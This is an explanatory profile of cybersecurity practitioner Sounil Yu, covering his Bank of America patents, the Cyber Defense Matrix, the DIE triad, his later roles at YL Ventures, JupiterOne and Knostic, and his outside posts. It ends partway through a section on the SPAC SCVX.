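# Sounil Yu: a career in cybersecurity, from Bank of America to Knostic

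## What is Yu's background, and what did he do at Bank of America?

Sounil Yu is an American cybersecurity practitioner. He was a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, and then spent about seven years at Bank of America, where he held the unusual title of chief security scientist. Security professionals know him best for the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid he devised at the bank for sorting security products and tasks. He later co-founded Knostic, an AI security company, with Gadi Evron. During his career he has also defended networks, evaluated security products for a very large buyer and advised venture investors.

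A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security. Much of the job is choosing security controls, which are tools, processes or rules that reduce a security risk. Examples include antivirus programs and a rule that two people must approve every large payment. A big bank runs many controls, vendors offer more every year, and the CISO has to decide which are worth the money.

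FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for quantifying that decision. An analyst estimates how often a loss is likely to happen and how large it is likely to be, then combines the two to express the risk in money. If criminals try a certain fraud on a company twenty times a year, one attempt in forty succeeds, and each success costs $400,000, the company should expect one loss every two years, or an average of $200,000 a year. A control that halves the success rate would save an average of $100,000 a year, so it is worth buying at $50,000 a year. Real analyses use ranges instead of single numbers because nobody knows the inputs exactly, and the results are only as good as the estimates. The common alternative is a chart that rates each risk red, amber or green, which a CISO can't compare with the price of a control.

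### Education and consulting

Yu holds bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Duke University and a master's in electrical engineering from Virginia Tech, according to the National Security Institute at George Mason University, where he has been a fellow. *Sounil Yu*, his profile at the security advisory firm IANS, lists the same three degrees, along with certificates in forensic analysis and penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). Neither source gives any years. The economics degree is relevant to his later work, a good deal of which is about how to spend a limited security budget.

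Yu gives the fullest account of his time at Booz Allen in *Expert Voices Thought Leader*, an undated interview on the website of the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association. He said that he did research in network analysis and designed the security architecture of major networks, which is the overall plan of which controls go where and how they fit together. Some of his projects involved building layered defences around US military and government networks. Any single control will sometimes fail, so defences are layered to make an attacker who gets past one control face another. He also helped to remove intruders who had already got in, which requires finding every foothold, since an intruder who keeps one can come back.

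The interview is recruitment material, with questions about what makes the firm special, so its praise of Booz Allen deserves little weight. Yu's description of his work is more useful, and it helps date the interview. He spoke of the launch of the Department of Homeland Security as a past event, so the interview took place after 2002, and he was at the bank by early 2013.

Very little else about this period is public. Booz Allen hired Yu through its employee referral programme, from a company he described only as an accounting organisation that offered consulting. Dark Reading's *Sounil Yu*, a short biography on a security news site, says he improved security at "several Fortune 100 companies and government agencies" while at Booz Allen. The National Security Institute jokes that he worked with companies that have three-letter stock symbols and "secretive three letter agencies" that are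 not traded. Neither biography names an agency, though readers will think of the CIA or the NSA, and an outsider cannot check what he did for any of them.

### The post at Bank of America

Yu joined the bank by March 2013 and had left by early April 2020. The first firm date is 15 March 2013, when Bank of America applied for a patent on Yu's method for identifying the computers behind malicious web requests (Yu, 2015, *Malicious request attribution*). He probably arrived somewhat earlier, since an application takes time to draft. On 6 April 2020, Security Magazine's *Sounil Yu Joins YL Ventures as Chief Information Security Officer-in-Residence* (2020) announced his move to a venture capital firm and described him as the bank's former chief security scientist.

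Sources differ on how long he held that title. According to the April announcement, he had spent seven years at the bank, "most recently" as chief security scientist. According to the introduction to Security Magazine's interview *5 Minutes with Sounil Yu, CISO-in-Residence at YL Ventures* (2020), published sixteen days later, he had held the post itself for seven years. The announcement is probably right, because the introduction repeats much of it almost word for word and looks like a loose shortening of it. Seven years before April 2020 is spring 2013, which fits the patent date. The date he became chief security scientist is not public.

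His job title has no standard meaning. The National Security Institute says he led a team at the bank, drawn from several departments, that looked for new approaches to hard security problems and served as a "challenge function", a term for people whose job is to question other teams' decisions. UNC Charlotte's *The Cyber Defense Matrix*, the programme entry for a talk he gave while still at the bank, calls the group the Security Innovation Team and says it ran "crazy experiments". It also credits him with setting up and protecting startups inside a large company, which presumably meant shielding small projects from the bank's procedures. Biographies of this kind usually come from the speaker or the employer, and these list duties but almost no results.

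In his job at Bank of America, Yu met hundreds of early-stage security companies that were trying to sell to the bank, he told Security Magazine. He first drew up the Cyber Defense Matrix to work out what they all did.

Yu also pioneered the bank's adoption of FAIR to help its security team understand and evaluate risk better, according to Security Magazine's *Security's Most Influential People in Security 2020* (2020). The magazine did not report how far the method spread or whether it changed any spending decisions. It also listed him as "University Dean" of the bank's internal training programme and executive sponsor of DevCon, an internal conference.

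Yu also worked on behalf of the wider industry, leading the measurements and metrics working group of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn each other of attacks. According to Security Magazine, the group aimed to create a single set of measurements that firms could use to assess their security consistently and report on it to executives. Without shared definitions, one bank might count a computer as protected when security software is installed and another only when the software is up to date, so both could report 95 per cent and mean different things.

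Yu also co-chaired the OpenC2 group at the standards body OASIS. OpenC2 is a common language for commands between security products. For example, one vendor's monitoring tool may detect an attack that another vendor's firewall could block. Without a shared language, an engineer has to write a custom connection between the two products, or a person has to read the alert and enter the block by hand. With one, the monitoring tool can send the firewall a standard instruction, and the response happens at machine speed. The profile doesn't give dates for either role or describe Yu's share of the work.

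Yu told Security Magazine that he was proudest of the internship programmes he had led over the previous decade, which he said had trained more than 500 people. The National Security Institute describes a "nationally recognized" programme with more than 300 students, mentioning it directly after his work before the bank. UNC Charlotte says he oversaw dozens of interns every summer at the bank. These accounts can all be true. The decade before 2020 began before he joined Bank of America, so the 500 probably covers more than one employer and the 300 a single programme. Forty interns a summer for seven summers would make 280. Every figure comes from Yu or from a biography, and neither employer seems to have published a count.

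### The patents

Patents are the best evidence of Yu's technical work at Bank of America because they give dates and inventors' names and describe the ideas in full. Biographies from 2020 onward credit Yu with 22 patents. The inventor database Patent Leaderboard lists 25, but three are for an unmanned delivery vehicle and are unrelated to security. The other 22 date from January 2015 to November 2018, and Yu is the sole inventor on 17.

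The total of 22 patents overstates the number of separate inventions, because a company can file follow-up applications on the same idea and receive a patent for each. The 22 share only 15 titles. Three cover one way of storing a graph database (a database of things and the links between them), and another three cover one system for scoring security technologies. Bank of America also patents often, and announced a record year for patents in 2021 (Bank of America, 2022). Yu still stood out in 2017, when his nine patents placed him tenth among the bank's 563 inventors in Patent Leaderboard's *Sounil Yu*.

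Bank of America is the named owner of every patent described here, as is normal for inventions made at work, so Yu could not simply take them to a later employer. A patent shows only that someone described an idea in detail and that an examiner accepted it as new. It is unknown whether the bank ever built these systems.

One of the earliest, *Malware detection and computer monitoring methods* (Yu, 2015), describes a way to detect new malware (malicious software). Antivirus programs mostly recognise malware by its signature, a known stretch of code, and so miss anything new. Programs that look for suspicious behaviour instead raise false alarms and slow the computer down. Yu noted that sophisticated malware often removes other malware when it arrives, so as not to compete with it for the machine. The defender can therefore plant a harmless file or setting that looks like the trace of an old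 infection, set the antivirus program to ignore it, and watch whether it disappears. If it does, something has probably just cleaned the machine. The system then alerts the security staff, and it can also cut the computer off from the network, update the antivirus program before running a scan, and list whatever the user downloaded in the minutes or hours before.

The method takes little effort, since it involves watching one file instead of thousands. It can also reveal antivirus software that an employee has installed without permission. Such a program would delete the fake trace too, so the system can compare the software on the machine with an approved list. The method doesn't detect malware that leaves its rivals alone. Yu answered that such malware tends to be older and cruder, and that ordinary scanning is more likely to stop it. That is a reasonable answer for older malware, but a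 new, quiet program that ignores its rivals would escape both methods. So although a missing trace is a good warning, a machine may still be infected when the trace is in place.

Patent 10,049,193, which the bank applied for in January 2016, deals with stolen documents. Once a thief has copied a confidential file, its owner cannot reach the copy, because it sits on someone else's computer. Antivirus companies can, in a sense, since their software runs on millions of machines. The method in Bank of America's *System for neutralizing misappropriated electronic files* is to turn that reach to the owner's advantage:

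1. The company learns that someone has stolen a file.
2. It notes features that identify the file, such as the author's name, the time of the last change, the size, or the hash. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents that works as a fingerprint.
3. It makes a second file with the same features and none of the secrets. The decoy is a program, where the original was a document, and it can have the marks of malware.
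4. It submits the decoy to an antivirus company, which adds those features to its list of known threats.
5. Antivirus software around the world then looks for files with those features, and quarantines or deletes the stolen copies along with the decoy.

The company reveals neither the document's contents nor the theft. The plan is ingenious but has some serious difficulties. Modern hash functions are designed to prevent anyone from making a new file with the same hash as an existing one. A thief can easily change the other features, such as author and timestamp, and innocent files may share them. The thief also has to be running the right antivirus software. The plan depends on an antivirus company mistaking a harmless file for a dangerous one, and anyone else could use the same trick to get other people's files deleted. Bank of America included a simpler alternative, in which the owner just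 sends the identifying features to the antivirus company. That avoids the hash problem, but the antivirus company has to agree to help.

Yu had a lasting interest in deception as a defense. His last security patent, 10,135,867 of November 2018, covers "dynamically updated computing environments for detecting and capturing unauthorized computer activities", and Patent Leaderboard's *Sounil Yu* lists it as one of the bank's. The general technique is to let an intruder into a realistic decoy system, where defenders can watch and the intruder can do no harm. The updates matter because a decoy that never changes soon looks fake.

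Patent 9,843,600 is the closest to a CISO's daily work and to what Yu later became known for. The patent, *System for determining effectiveness and allocation of information security technologies* (Yu, 2017), describes a way to score all of an organisation's controls together and work out what to buy next. The bank filed the first version in December 2015. The scoring uses a grid, an early form of the Cyber Defense Matrix, with five kinds of resource on one side (devices, applications, networks, data and people) and five functions on the other (identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering).

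Each control gets a score C between 0 and 1. A tool that detects half of all network intrusions scores 0.5. Where there are no data, knowledgeable staff supply an estimate. The controls that belong in the same box of the grid then combine into a score E for the box:

E = 1 − (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × … × (1 − Cₓ)

Each term in brackets is the share of cases in which one control fails, and the product of the terms is the share in which all the controls fail. Three controls with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.39. The same formula combines the boxes in each row and each column into what Yu called defence-in-depth scores. In his example, the applications row scores 0.45 and the recovery column 0.46. Adding the ten scores and multiplying the sum by ten gives a total out of 100.

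The system can also project the scores into the future. Each box has a half-life, the time its controls take to lose half their effectiveness as attackers adapt. With a half-life of three years, a box that scores 0.4 today will score 0.2 in three years. The user also enters a budget and a list of possible purchases with their prices and scores. The system tries every combination within the budget and recommends the one with the highest result. In the example above, a new control with a score of 0.5 for recovering applications would raise the applications row to about 0.72 and the recovery column to about 0.73, adding roughly 5.5 points to the total.

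Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the controls fail independently, and two products that rely on the same list of known threats will often miss the same attack. Combining a whole row this way is even more doubtful. A company with a perfect inventory of its applications but no protection for them would score 1 for applications, the highest possible mark, although an inventory does not stop an attack. Because the formula is the same at both levels, a row's score depends only on which controls it contains, not on how they are spread across the boxes, so the total may not reveal an empty box if the rest of its row and column are strong. Yu presented this formula as an illustration and allowed for others, including weighted sums. A CISO who used this formula would do better to look at each box than to trust the total.

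## What is the Cyber Defense Matrix, and how has it been used?

The Cyber Defense Matrix is a grid of 25 boxes. Each column is a job that security teams do, each row is a kind of thing they defend, and every product or task goes in one box. Yu devised it to sort the products startups were offering the bank. Yu (2022), in *Cyber Defense Matrix*, gave three reasons this was hard: there were a great many startups, the bank's systems were large and complicated, and buyers and sellers had no common way to describe a need and the product that would meet it. He compared the market to a grocery store with all the food in one heap on the floor. A shopper cannot compare two brands of rice, and has to search the whole heap to be sure it contains no rice.

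### The grid and its rules

The columns come from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced in 2014, according to ASIS International's *Fast Facts*. The names of its five original functions are everyday words that overlap, so Yu gave them narrower meanings:

- **Identify:** list what the company has, decide what matters most and find the weaknesses.
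- **Protect:** fix the weaknesses and block attacks.
- **Detect:** work out whether an attacker has got in.
- **Respond:** contain the attack and remove the attacker.
- **Recover:** return to normal.

Identify and protect come before a successful attack, and the other three come after it. In Yu's example, knowing that a house is wooden is identifying, and noticing that it is on fire is detecting. The 2018 edition of the NIST framework listed vulnerability scanning under both identify and detect. Yu puts it only under identify, because a scan looks for weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them.

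The rows are the five asset classes:

- **Devices:** computers, phones and routers, with their operating systems and any software the company bought.
- **Applications:** software that the company writes or maintains itself.
- **Networks:** the paths and protocols that carry traffic, but not the equipment.
- **Data:** information, wherever it is.
- **Users:** people and their accounts.

Yu counts Microsoft Office as part of a device because a company fixes a flaw in it by installing the maker's patch on each computer, just as it does for Windows. A company fixes its own software by changing the code, which requires different tools and often different people.

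Yu's strictest rule is that a capability goes in only one box. The user has to decide what a product mainly does, and to what, and ignore its side effects. Almost any security product protects data indirectly, so without this rule the data row would contain almost every product. Words such as "helps" and "supports" in a sales brochure usually indicate a side effect. Yu admitted that he often wants to put a product in several boxes, and called doing so "a cop-out". If a product really does two jobs, he recommends splitting it into its parts and placing each one separately.

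A scale below the grid shows how much each function depends on technology, people and process. Technology matters most on the left, people matter more towards the right, and process matters equally throughout. Software can list a company's computers unattended, but a person has to judge whether a strange login is an attack. A company that buys detection tools therefore also needs people to read the alerts. The scale has no units, and some readers think technology plays a larger part on the right than it shows. Yu replied that the evidence he had seen supported his view and that he would welcome more.

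### A worked example

Suppose a retailer owns the eight products in bold below. The other entries are examples from Yu's 2022 chart of what security companies were selling.

| | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Vulnerability scanner | **Antivirus** | Endpoint detection | Endpoint forensics | – |
| Applications | Code testing | **Web application firewall** | Application intrusion detection | – | – |
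| Networks | Network scanner | **Firewall** | Traffic analysis | Network forensics | – |
| Data | Data discovery | **Data loss prevention** | Leak discovery | Breach response | **Backup** |
| Users | **Phishing simulation** | **Security training** | **User behaviour analytics** | – | – |

Antivirus and ordinary firewalls are easy to place in the matrix. A web application firewall, which screens requests to a website, sits on the network but goes under applications because it protects the website. A phishing simulation sends employees fake scam emails to see who clicks, so it is the equivalent of a vulnerability scan for people, and training is the equivalent of a patch. User behaviour analytics looks for signs that an employee, or someone using an employee's account, is acting maliciously.

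Data loss prevention software can stop confidential files from leaving the company. Many companies set it only to keep a log, because blocking interrupts legitimate work. It still belongs under protect, because its purpose is the same whatever the settings. Backup goes under recover because staff need the copies only after an attack, even though they make them beforehand.

Yu puts intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for suspicious traffic and raise alerts, under protect, though most newcomers would look for them under detect. In his view, detection happens when a person judges the alerts, and the system itself is like an intrusion blocker with the blocking turned off. This is consistent with how he treats data loss prevention.

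Yu classifies email filters inconsistently. He lists routers under devices and email filtering under networks, which follows from his definitions. In a later chapter, he moves email gateways to devices, arguing that they control access to the mail program on someone's computer. His chart of the market then puts them back under networks. Since Yu himself puts a common product in two places, two companies that compare their grids may find differences unrelated to their security. A company would do well to write down its own rule for such cases and follow it.

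### What an empty box means

The retailer could fill 11 of its 17 empty boxes with products from Yu's chart. The chart has no products for the other six, which are the recover boxes for every asset class except data and the respond boxes for applications and users.

Products or services may still exist to fill those six gaps, because the chart shows only a sample of product types. Elsewhere in the book, Yu fills one of the six, applications and respond, with services that absorb a flood of hostile traffic to an application. Companies can also do a job without a security product. Replacing an infected laptop with a clean one is recovery, and escorting a malicious employee out of the building is a response.

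Some gaps are deliberate. A company that can tolerate more risk may leave a gap to save money, as Yu explained in TechTarget's *Cyber Defense Matrix makes sense of chaotic security market* (2021). A high-speed trading firm can't accept a control that slows its connections, however good it is. A full box can also hide incomplete coverage, since antivirus on a tenth of the retailer's computers would fill the same box as antivirus on all of them.

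An empty box is therefore a reason to ask who does that job and whether anyone needs to. Yu says the grid can reveal that a capability available for one asset class is missing for another, but not what new capabilities a technology such as quantum computing will require.

### Other uses in the book

Much of the 2022 book is about using the same grid for purposes other than shopping, such as measurement. Yu ranks measurements in five levels, from easy to hard. For antivirus, a company would ask whether it has any, what share of its computers have it, how many of the features are switched on, how well it stops attacks, and whether it is worth the cost. The company can then grade each box from A to F for the quality of its measurements. An A means that the company has good information about that box, even if the information shows that its security is poor.

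Yu also sorted into the matrix 709 measurements from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of recommended controls. He found that 460 were about protecting and only 17 were about recovering, all for data. A company that used all 709 would still have no measure of how fast it could rebuild its networks or replace its computers. When a box has no measurements, Yu suggests adapting one from a neighbouring box. For example, a company that times how long it takes to quarantine an infected computer can also time how long it takes to isolate corrupted data.

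For planning, Yu fills in the grid five times: with what the company has, what rules and good practice require, where the risks are, what the market sells, and what the business will not accept. He then lays the five versions on top of each other. The decision is easy when a box has a legal requirement, an unaddressed risk, a product for sale and no objection from the business. If the business objects, the security team has to negotiate. For instance, good practice is to remove software developers' administrator rights on their own computers, but developers often can't work without those rights.

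This is also his answer to the complaint that the matrix gives no advice on priorities. He agrees, and compares it to a map, which doesn't determine the destination. He treats the five asset classes as equally important so that nobody overlooks one, but accepts that they may not be equal in a particular company. The extra layers supply the priorities, but the company has to fill them in, and the result depends on its own judgement of the risks.

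In another chapter, Yu divides the work between the department that owns an asset, which does most of the identifying, protecting and recovering, and the security team, which detects and responds. Similarly, a building's owner looks after fire safety and repairs, and the fire brigade puts out the fire. Yu argues that human resources should run security training because it runs all the other training, and that the security team should only set the content and schedule. He calls this the efficient arrangement but concedes that it may not be the most effective one if only the security team has people who can do the job.

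The grid can also guide an investigation. In Yu's example, a computer is behaving strangely even though it is fully patched and properly configured. The investigator moves to the users row and finds that the computer's owner failed the last phishing test and has not done the training. The next box shows that the owner recently clicked on a real scam email.

The last main use is deciding which security products to drop. Yu observed that vendors usually expand along a row, for example from finding weaknesses in computers to fixing them, and sometimes down a column. A buyer can use this pattern to guess which of its small specialist products a larger supplier will soon duplicate, and use the matrix to see exactly what it would lose by cancelling one. Yu thinks some overlap is useful. A specialist tool may examine computers in depth while a broader one follows an attacker from a computer to a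 database, and a critical system may justify a second layer of defense.

### Its spread and reputation

The matrix must date from 2014 or 2015, since it uses the functions of the NIST framework and an early form of it appears in the bank's patent application of December 2015. TechTarget dates it to 2015. Yu presented it at the RSA Conference, a major security industry event, in 2016 and 2019. It became a project of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, on 1 May 2017. According to OWASP's *Cyber Defense Matrix*, anyone may copy, adapt and sell the matrix if they credit Yu and share their version on similar terms.

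The book followed in 2022 from JupiterOne Press, an imprint of Yu's employer at the time, and a conference on the matrix took place in 2023. Knostic's *Cyber Defense Matrix book* page now offers the book as a download in return for contact details. The matrix has no official software. Knostic's *mental models*, a blog post that appears to be by Yu, replies "Yes, it's Powerpoint" to people who ask for some.

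It is hard to tell how many organisations use the matrix. Yu told TechTarget in 2021 that hundreds of major ones did, but that is his own figure. He also wrote that the CIS controls "align with" the matrix, which means that they can be sorted into its boxes but doesn't show that CIS adopted it.

Most of the praise comes from people with some connection to Yu. Dan Geer, a respected security researcher, and Wendy Nather, then head of a team of advisers at Cisco, wrote forewords to the book. Geer called the matrix "simple without being simplistic". Nather liked that it makes buyers ask what a product does and what it acts on. Both know the field well, but forewords are endorsements, and Yu thanks Nather in the book for being a "fierce advocate".

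Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the matrix. A simple one would be to have several analysts separately place the same fifty products in the grid, then count how often they agree. A harder one would be to find out whether companies that use the matrix waste less money or miss fewer gaps than similar companies that don't. Until someone does this, the case for the matrix is that it is free, quick to learn and easy to try.

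### Tactical detail, "Govern" and AI

Yu does not recommend the matrix for detailed work. A single box, such as the one for detecting attacks on devices, covers many attacker techniques, so a team that wants to check its defences against each technique would do better with ATT&CK, a catalogue of them from the non-profit MITRE. He also accepts that the matrix is a poor fit for building secure systems, because it starts with a list of existing assets.

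He advised readers not to add rows or columns. Later, on 26 February 2024, NIST released version 2.0 of its framework, which added a sixth function, Govern, according to the law firm Cooley. NIST's *CSF 2.0 Webinar Series* describes governance as setting objectives and direction and monitoring performance. Examples include deciding how much risk to accept and who is accountable for it.

Yu does not appear to have said publicly whether the original grid should get a sixth column for Govern. When an audience member at a 2024 conference told him that his slide needed updating, he answered the rest of the question but did not address that point. Leaving Govern out is defensible, because a board sets its risk appetite for the whole company and would probably write much the same thing in all five boxes.

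He and Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, have since made a separate grid, with all six functions, for defending AI systems. *The AI Defense Matrix* divides the Govern column by asset in a way that looks useful. For training data, the column covers where a dataset came from and whether the company has a licence for it. For AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, it covers what they have permission to do.

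The AI grid has eight rows, grouped under the five original asset classes. Three are kinds of data: AI models, their training data, and the prompts and documents they handle in use. The others are the platforms that run AI, the tools that connect it to other software, the code it writes, the gateways that carry its traffic, and the identities of AI agents. An asset gets a row only if defending it requires measures specific to AI. The original matrix therefore still covers employees who use chatbots, in its users row, and ordinary security products that use AI.

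Zeltser wrote in a 2026 article for SANS, a security training organisation, that he had spent a day among vendors at that year's RSA Conference and could not tell which of them sold controls he needed. He said he and Yu were "not certain" they had grouped the eight classes correctly, and asked readers to fill in a survey. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* has what looks like a later version of the grouping, with the gateways row renamed "AI Traffic". That is closer to Yu's old definition of a network as a path, although the row still includes the gateways themselves, which the original matrix would count as devices.

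Yu also has a commercial interest in this grid. One of its boxes calls for an inventory of oversharing by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Oversharing is when an AI assistant gives employees company information they don't need for their jobs, and Knostic sells a product to prevent it.

### The DIE triad

Yu's other well-known idea came from the emptiest column of the matrix, recovery. He wondered why so few companies sold products for it, and at first thought the reason was that functions on that side of the grid depend more on people. Later he came to think that the industry had not yet turned to recovery. In the 2024 talk, he matched each function to a decade: companies learned to identify their computers in the 1980s, protect them in the 1990s, detect attacks in the 2000s and respond in the 2010s. Recovery falls in the 2020s, when ransomware, which locks victims'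 files until they pay, became the typical attack. The scheme is a little too neat, since companies were making backups long before 2020, but it explains what he was looking for.

Security people traditionally have three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. They call these the CIA triad, which has nothing to do with the agency. Yu proposed three properties that engineers can build into a system so that it needs less protection. Each one relieves the pressure on one of the traditional goals:

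- **Distributed (availability):** the system runs in many places, so the loss of one matters less.
- **Immutable (integrity):** nobody alters a component once it is running. Engineers replace it instead, so any change at all is a sign of tampering.
- **Ephemeral (confidentiality):** components and secrets don't last long. An intruder soon loses a foothold, and a stolen login code that expires in 30 seconds is of little use.

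Yu explains the difference with an analogy from cloud computing. Some systems are pets, which their owners name and nurse when they are sick, and others are cattle, which their owners replace. He wants companies to have as few pets as possible and to take on new ones only deliberately. His rough test is how long a system has been running. If a company patches everything within 90 days, it can treat any system younger than that as cattle and ask whether somebody really wants to keep an older one. Age is easy to measure, but it's an imperfect guide to importance, since a server that exists for one minute can hold the password to everything.

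The website *The DIE Triad* makes the strongest version of the argument and ends with the slogan "Death to CIA". Yu was more careful in his talk, where he said that the more a system has the three properties, the less it needs traditional protection, and that "we will always have pets". JupiterOne's *Ultra-reliable, Dynamic Network Architecture Demands Automated Security* calls the two triads complementary.

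Data that a company must keep is the hardest case. A hospital's patient records, for example, can't be ephemeral, because doctors will need them for years. Immutability helps, since the hospital can add corrections without altering the old entries, and tampering will be noticeable. Distribution helps keep the records available, but every extra copy is another place to steal them from. Short-lived servers don't prevent theft, because an attacker who controls one for a minute may have time to copy much of the database. The records still need encryption and strict limits on who can read them.

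Yu recognises that data "seems to be a pet" and proposes holding less of it, using privacy techniques such as collecting only what is necessary. That works well for a shop that can delete card numbers after each payment, but a hospital doesn't have that choice. Copado, a software company, concluded that the CIA triad suits information and the DIE triad suits infrastructure. A listener at the talk suggested the same division, and Yu replied that he had been "wrestling with that".

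He also suggested that security and resilience may be opposites, so that making a system more secure makes it less able to recover. This is sometimes true, as when security checks slow repairs. But ransomware gangs often try to destroy a victim's backups first, and a hospital that restricts access to its backups is both more secure and more likely to recover.

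## What did Yu do between Bank of America and Knostic?

Yu probably left Bank of America before the end of 2019, a few months earlier than the announcement of his next job suggests. His biography in SPACInsider's *SCVX Corporation* (2020), a profile of a company whose board he sat on, dates his time at the bank from 2012 to 2019. In January 2020, SearchSecurity's *SCVX launches with $230M IPO, eyes cybersecurity acquisition* already described him as the bank's former chief security scientist. He then spent a year at a venture capital firm and about two years at a software company.

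### YL Ventures

In April 2020, YL Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in Israeli cybersecurity startups, hired Yu full-time as "CISO-in-residence". He was already one of its 80 or so outside advisers. He told Security Magazine that the title was modeled on "entrepreneur-in-residence", a term for an experienced person who advises startups and their founders.

Yu's job as a CISO-in-residence was to tell founders what CISOs need and how large companies choose what to buy, rather than to defend a company's network as an ordinary CISO does. For example, he could tell a founder planning a new scanner that most banks already owned something similar, before the founder spent a year building it. According to Security Magazine, he would vet possible investments, help founders develop their ideas, and help startups find their first paying customers.

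He also wanted to find out whether the Cyber Defense Matrix could help an investor, since an empty box might be an opportunity for a new company. Yu (2021), in *I didn't want to be a CISO*, reported that the matrix had found gaps, but that it would take a few years to learn whether they were good investments. His caution was sensible, since a box can also be empty because nobody will pay to fill it. He doesn't seem to have published the outcome.

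Yu had limited himself to one year. The firm offered him longer, but he thought the post should go to someone with fresher ideas and "more recent scars". During that period he was also volunteer CISO for Project N95, which helped hospitals find protective equipment in the pandemic, according to SC Media's *Influencer of the Year*.

### JupiterOne

JupiterOne (2021), a software company in North Carolina, announced on 21 April 2021 that Yu was joining as CISO and head of research. Yu said he had begun to worry that his ideas were becoming too theoretical. Many of the newer uses of the matrix existed only as slides, and the CISOs who liked them had no time or engineers to try them. He wanted to build these uses into a working product and release the results as open source. He also hoped the product would automate most of his work as CISO and leave him time for research.

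JupiterOne's product keeps an inventory of a company's devices, accounts, code and permissions as a graph. It collects records from systems the company already uses, such as its cloud provider and device management software. Each record becomes a point in the graph, and each relationship between two records becomes a line.

Suppose a scanner finds the same serious flaw on 40 servers. An engineer can follow the graph from the flaw to each server, then to the server's permissions and the data they allow it to read. If only one of the 40 can read the customer database, the engineer should probably fix that one first. A plain list of servers would not show which one it is. However, the graph leaves out any system that nobody has connected to it.

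The company raised $70 million in 2022 at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Intel Capital, which gained an observer's seat on the board.

### The research

The main publication from Yu's research practice was *The State of Cyber Assets Report*, released in March 2022. In it, Henry, Yu and colleagues (2022) analysed inventories from 14 October 2021 for 1,270 organisations that used JupiterOne's product. They removed duplicates and sorted about 372 million records into the matrix's five asset classes and two extra groups, one for findings, such as alerts and known flaws, and one for policies, such as rules about who may use what.

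The average organisation had 165,633 assets, of which 32,190 were devices. Almost 90 per cent of the devices were cloud hosts, which are mostly rented virtual servers, and about 9 per cent were physical. About 60 per cent of the questions that security teams put to the graph followed no relationships, and another 31 per cent followed only one. Henry and colleagues concluded that most teams were still trying to learn what they owned.

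The 90 per cent figure is more representative of JupiterOne's customers than of companies in general. The researchers acknowledged that these customers tend to rely on the cloud and have less old equipment than most. The averages are means, so a few very large customers can raise them. The researchers also knew the size and industry of only 96 of the organisations.

Some of the other numbers are weaker. The report gives a figure of 120,561 assets per security worker, but the researchers didn't count the security workers. They assumed that 0.46 per cent of employees worked in security, the same share as in the US workforce as a whole, which works out at fewer than two per organisation. They said they hoped the real teams were larger.

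They also estimated that outside developers had written 91 per cent of the code, because only about 9 per cent had a record of changes made in-house. But some customers had not connected their in-house systems to the product, so the true share of in-house code may be higher. The report also departs from Yu's matrix by counting much outside software as applications instead of devices.

The report's main advice was to automate the inventory and pay more attention to relationships between assets, which is what JupiterOne's product is for. Automating the inventory is still reasonable advice, since nobody can track 32,000 devices in a spreadsheet.

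Yu had a smaller part in the next edition, JupiterOne's *The State of Cyber Assets Report* (2023), which Jasmine Henry wrote and Yu reviewed with five others. According to the report, the average organisation's assets had grown by 133 per cent in a year. However, the first edition had included users of the free version, while the second covered 228 organisations with enterprise accounts. Much of the apparent growth could come from that change.

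Yu also published his book on the matrix while at JupiterOne and wrote shorter pieces for the company's blog. His plan to turn slides into software at least partly succeeded, since JupiterOne adopted his asset classes for its research and put its data model on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It is unclear how many of his other uses for the matrix reached the product.

Yu probably left JupiterOne during 2023, but the exact date is not public. He was still CISO in December 2022, according to JupiterOne's *Sounil Yu honored with SANS Difference Makers Award* (2022), and the 2023 report also credits him as CISO. The Org, a website that compiles career profiles and is not always reliable, lists his start date at Knostic as October 2023.

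### Boards, conferences and teaching

Yu's biographies include a long and changing list of outside posts. The third column below relies mainly on his RSA Conference biography, which seems to be the newest. A post missing from it may have ended, or Yu may have left it out.

| Post | Known dates | Current? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Institute, fellow | From December 2019 | Probably | Institute's own page; start date from The Org |
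| IANS, faculty member | Unknown | Probably | IANS's own page |
| Carnegie Mellon, guest lecturer | From 2021 or earlier | Probably | Biographies and SC Media |
| FAIR Institute, board | 2020 or earlier to at least 2023 | Unclear | Biographies |
| Art into Science, co-chair | 2022 or earlier to at least 2023 | Unclear | Biographies |
| Cyber AB, board | During his time at Knostic | Unclear | One biography |
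| George Mason, adjunct professor | 2020 to 2021 | Probably not | Biographies and SC Media |
| Yeshiva University, teacher | 2021 | Probably not | Biography and SC Media |
| Strategic Cyber Ventures, adviser | 2020 | Probably not | Biographies |
| SCVX, director | January 2020 to at least 2021 | No | News report and biographies |

The National Security Institute is part of George Mason University's law school. Biographies describe Yu as a visiting fellow, fellow or senior fellow there, and the institute's own page lists him as a fellow of its Cyber and Tech Center. A position on the IANS faculty is not a university post.

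His most substantial teaching job was probably at George Mason's business school, where he taught the fundamentals of cybersecurity technologies, according to the National Security Institute. SC Media wrote in 2021 that he also "teaches at" Carnegie Mellon, but his own biographies mention only guest lectures.

The FAIR Institute promotes the risk method that Yu introduced at the bank. Biographies from around 2020 put him on its board of advisors, and later ones, such as his ISSA speaker page, call him a board member, which may refer to the same seat. At Art into Science, a cyber defence conference in which Gadi Evron was also involved, Yu first chaired the philosophy track, where participants try to define security concepts and find practical uses for them.

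The Cyber AB accredits the organisations that check whether US defence contractors meet the Pentagon's security rules. A seat on its board could be the most influential post in the table, but the only evidence that Yu held one is a speaker biography for Cybertech Global Tel Aviv, an industry conference.

According to The Org, Yu has also invested in five companies, including the security firms GreyNoise Intelligence and Sublime Security. Such investments are relevant when reading his charts of the security market.

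### What became of SCVX

SCVX was a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a company with no business of its own that raises money on the stock market to merge with a private company. The private company then becomes public without holding an initial public offering. If the SPAC doesn't find a company to merge with by its deadline, it returns the money.

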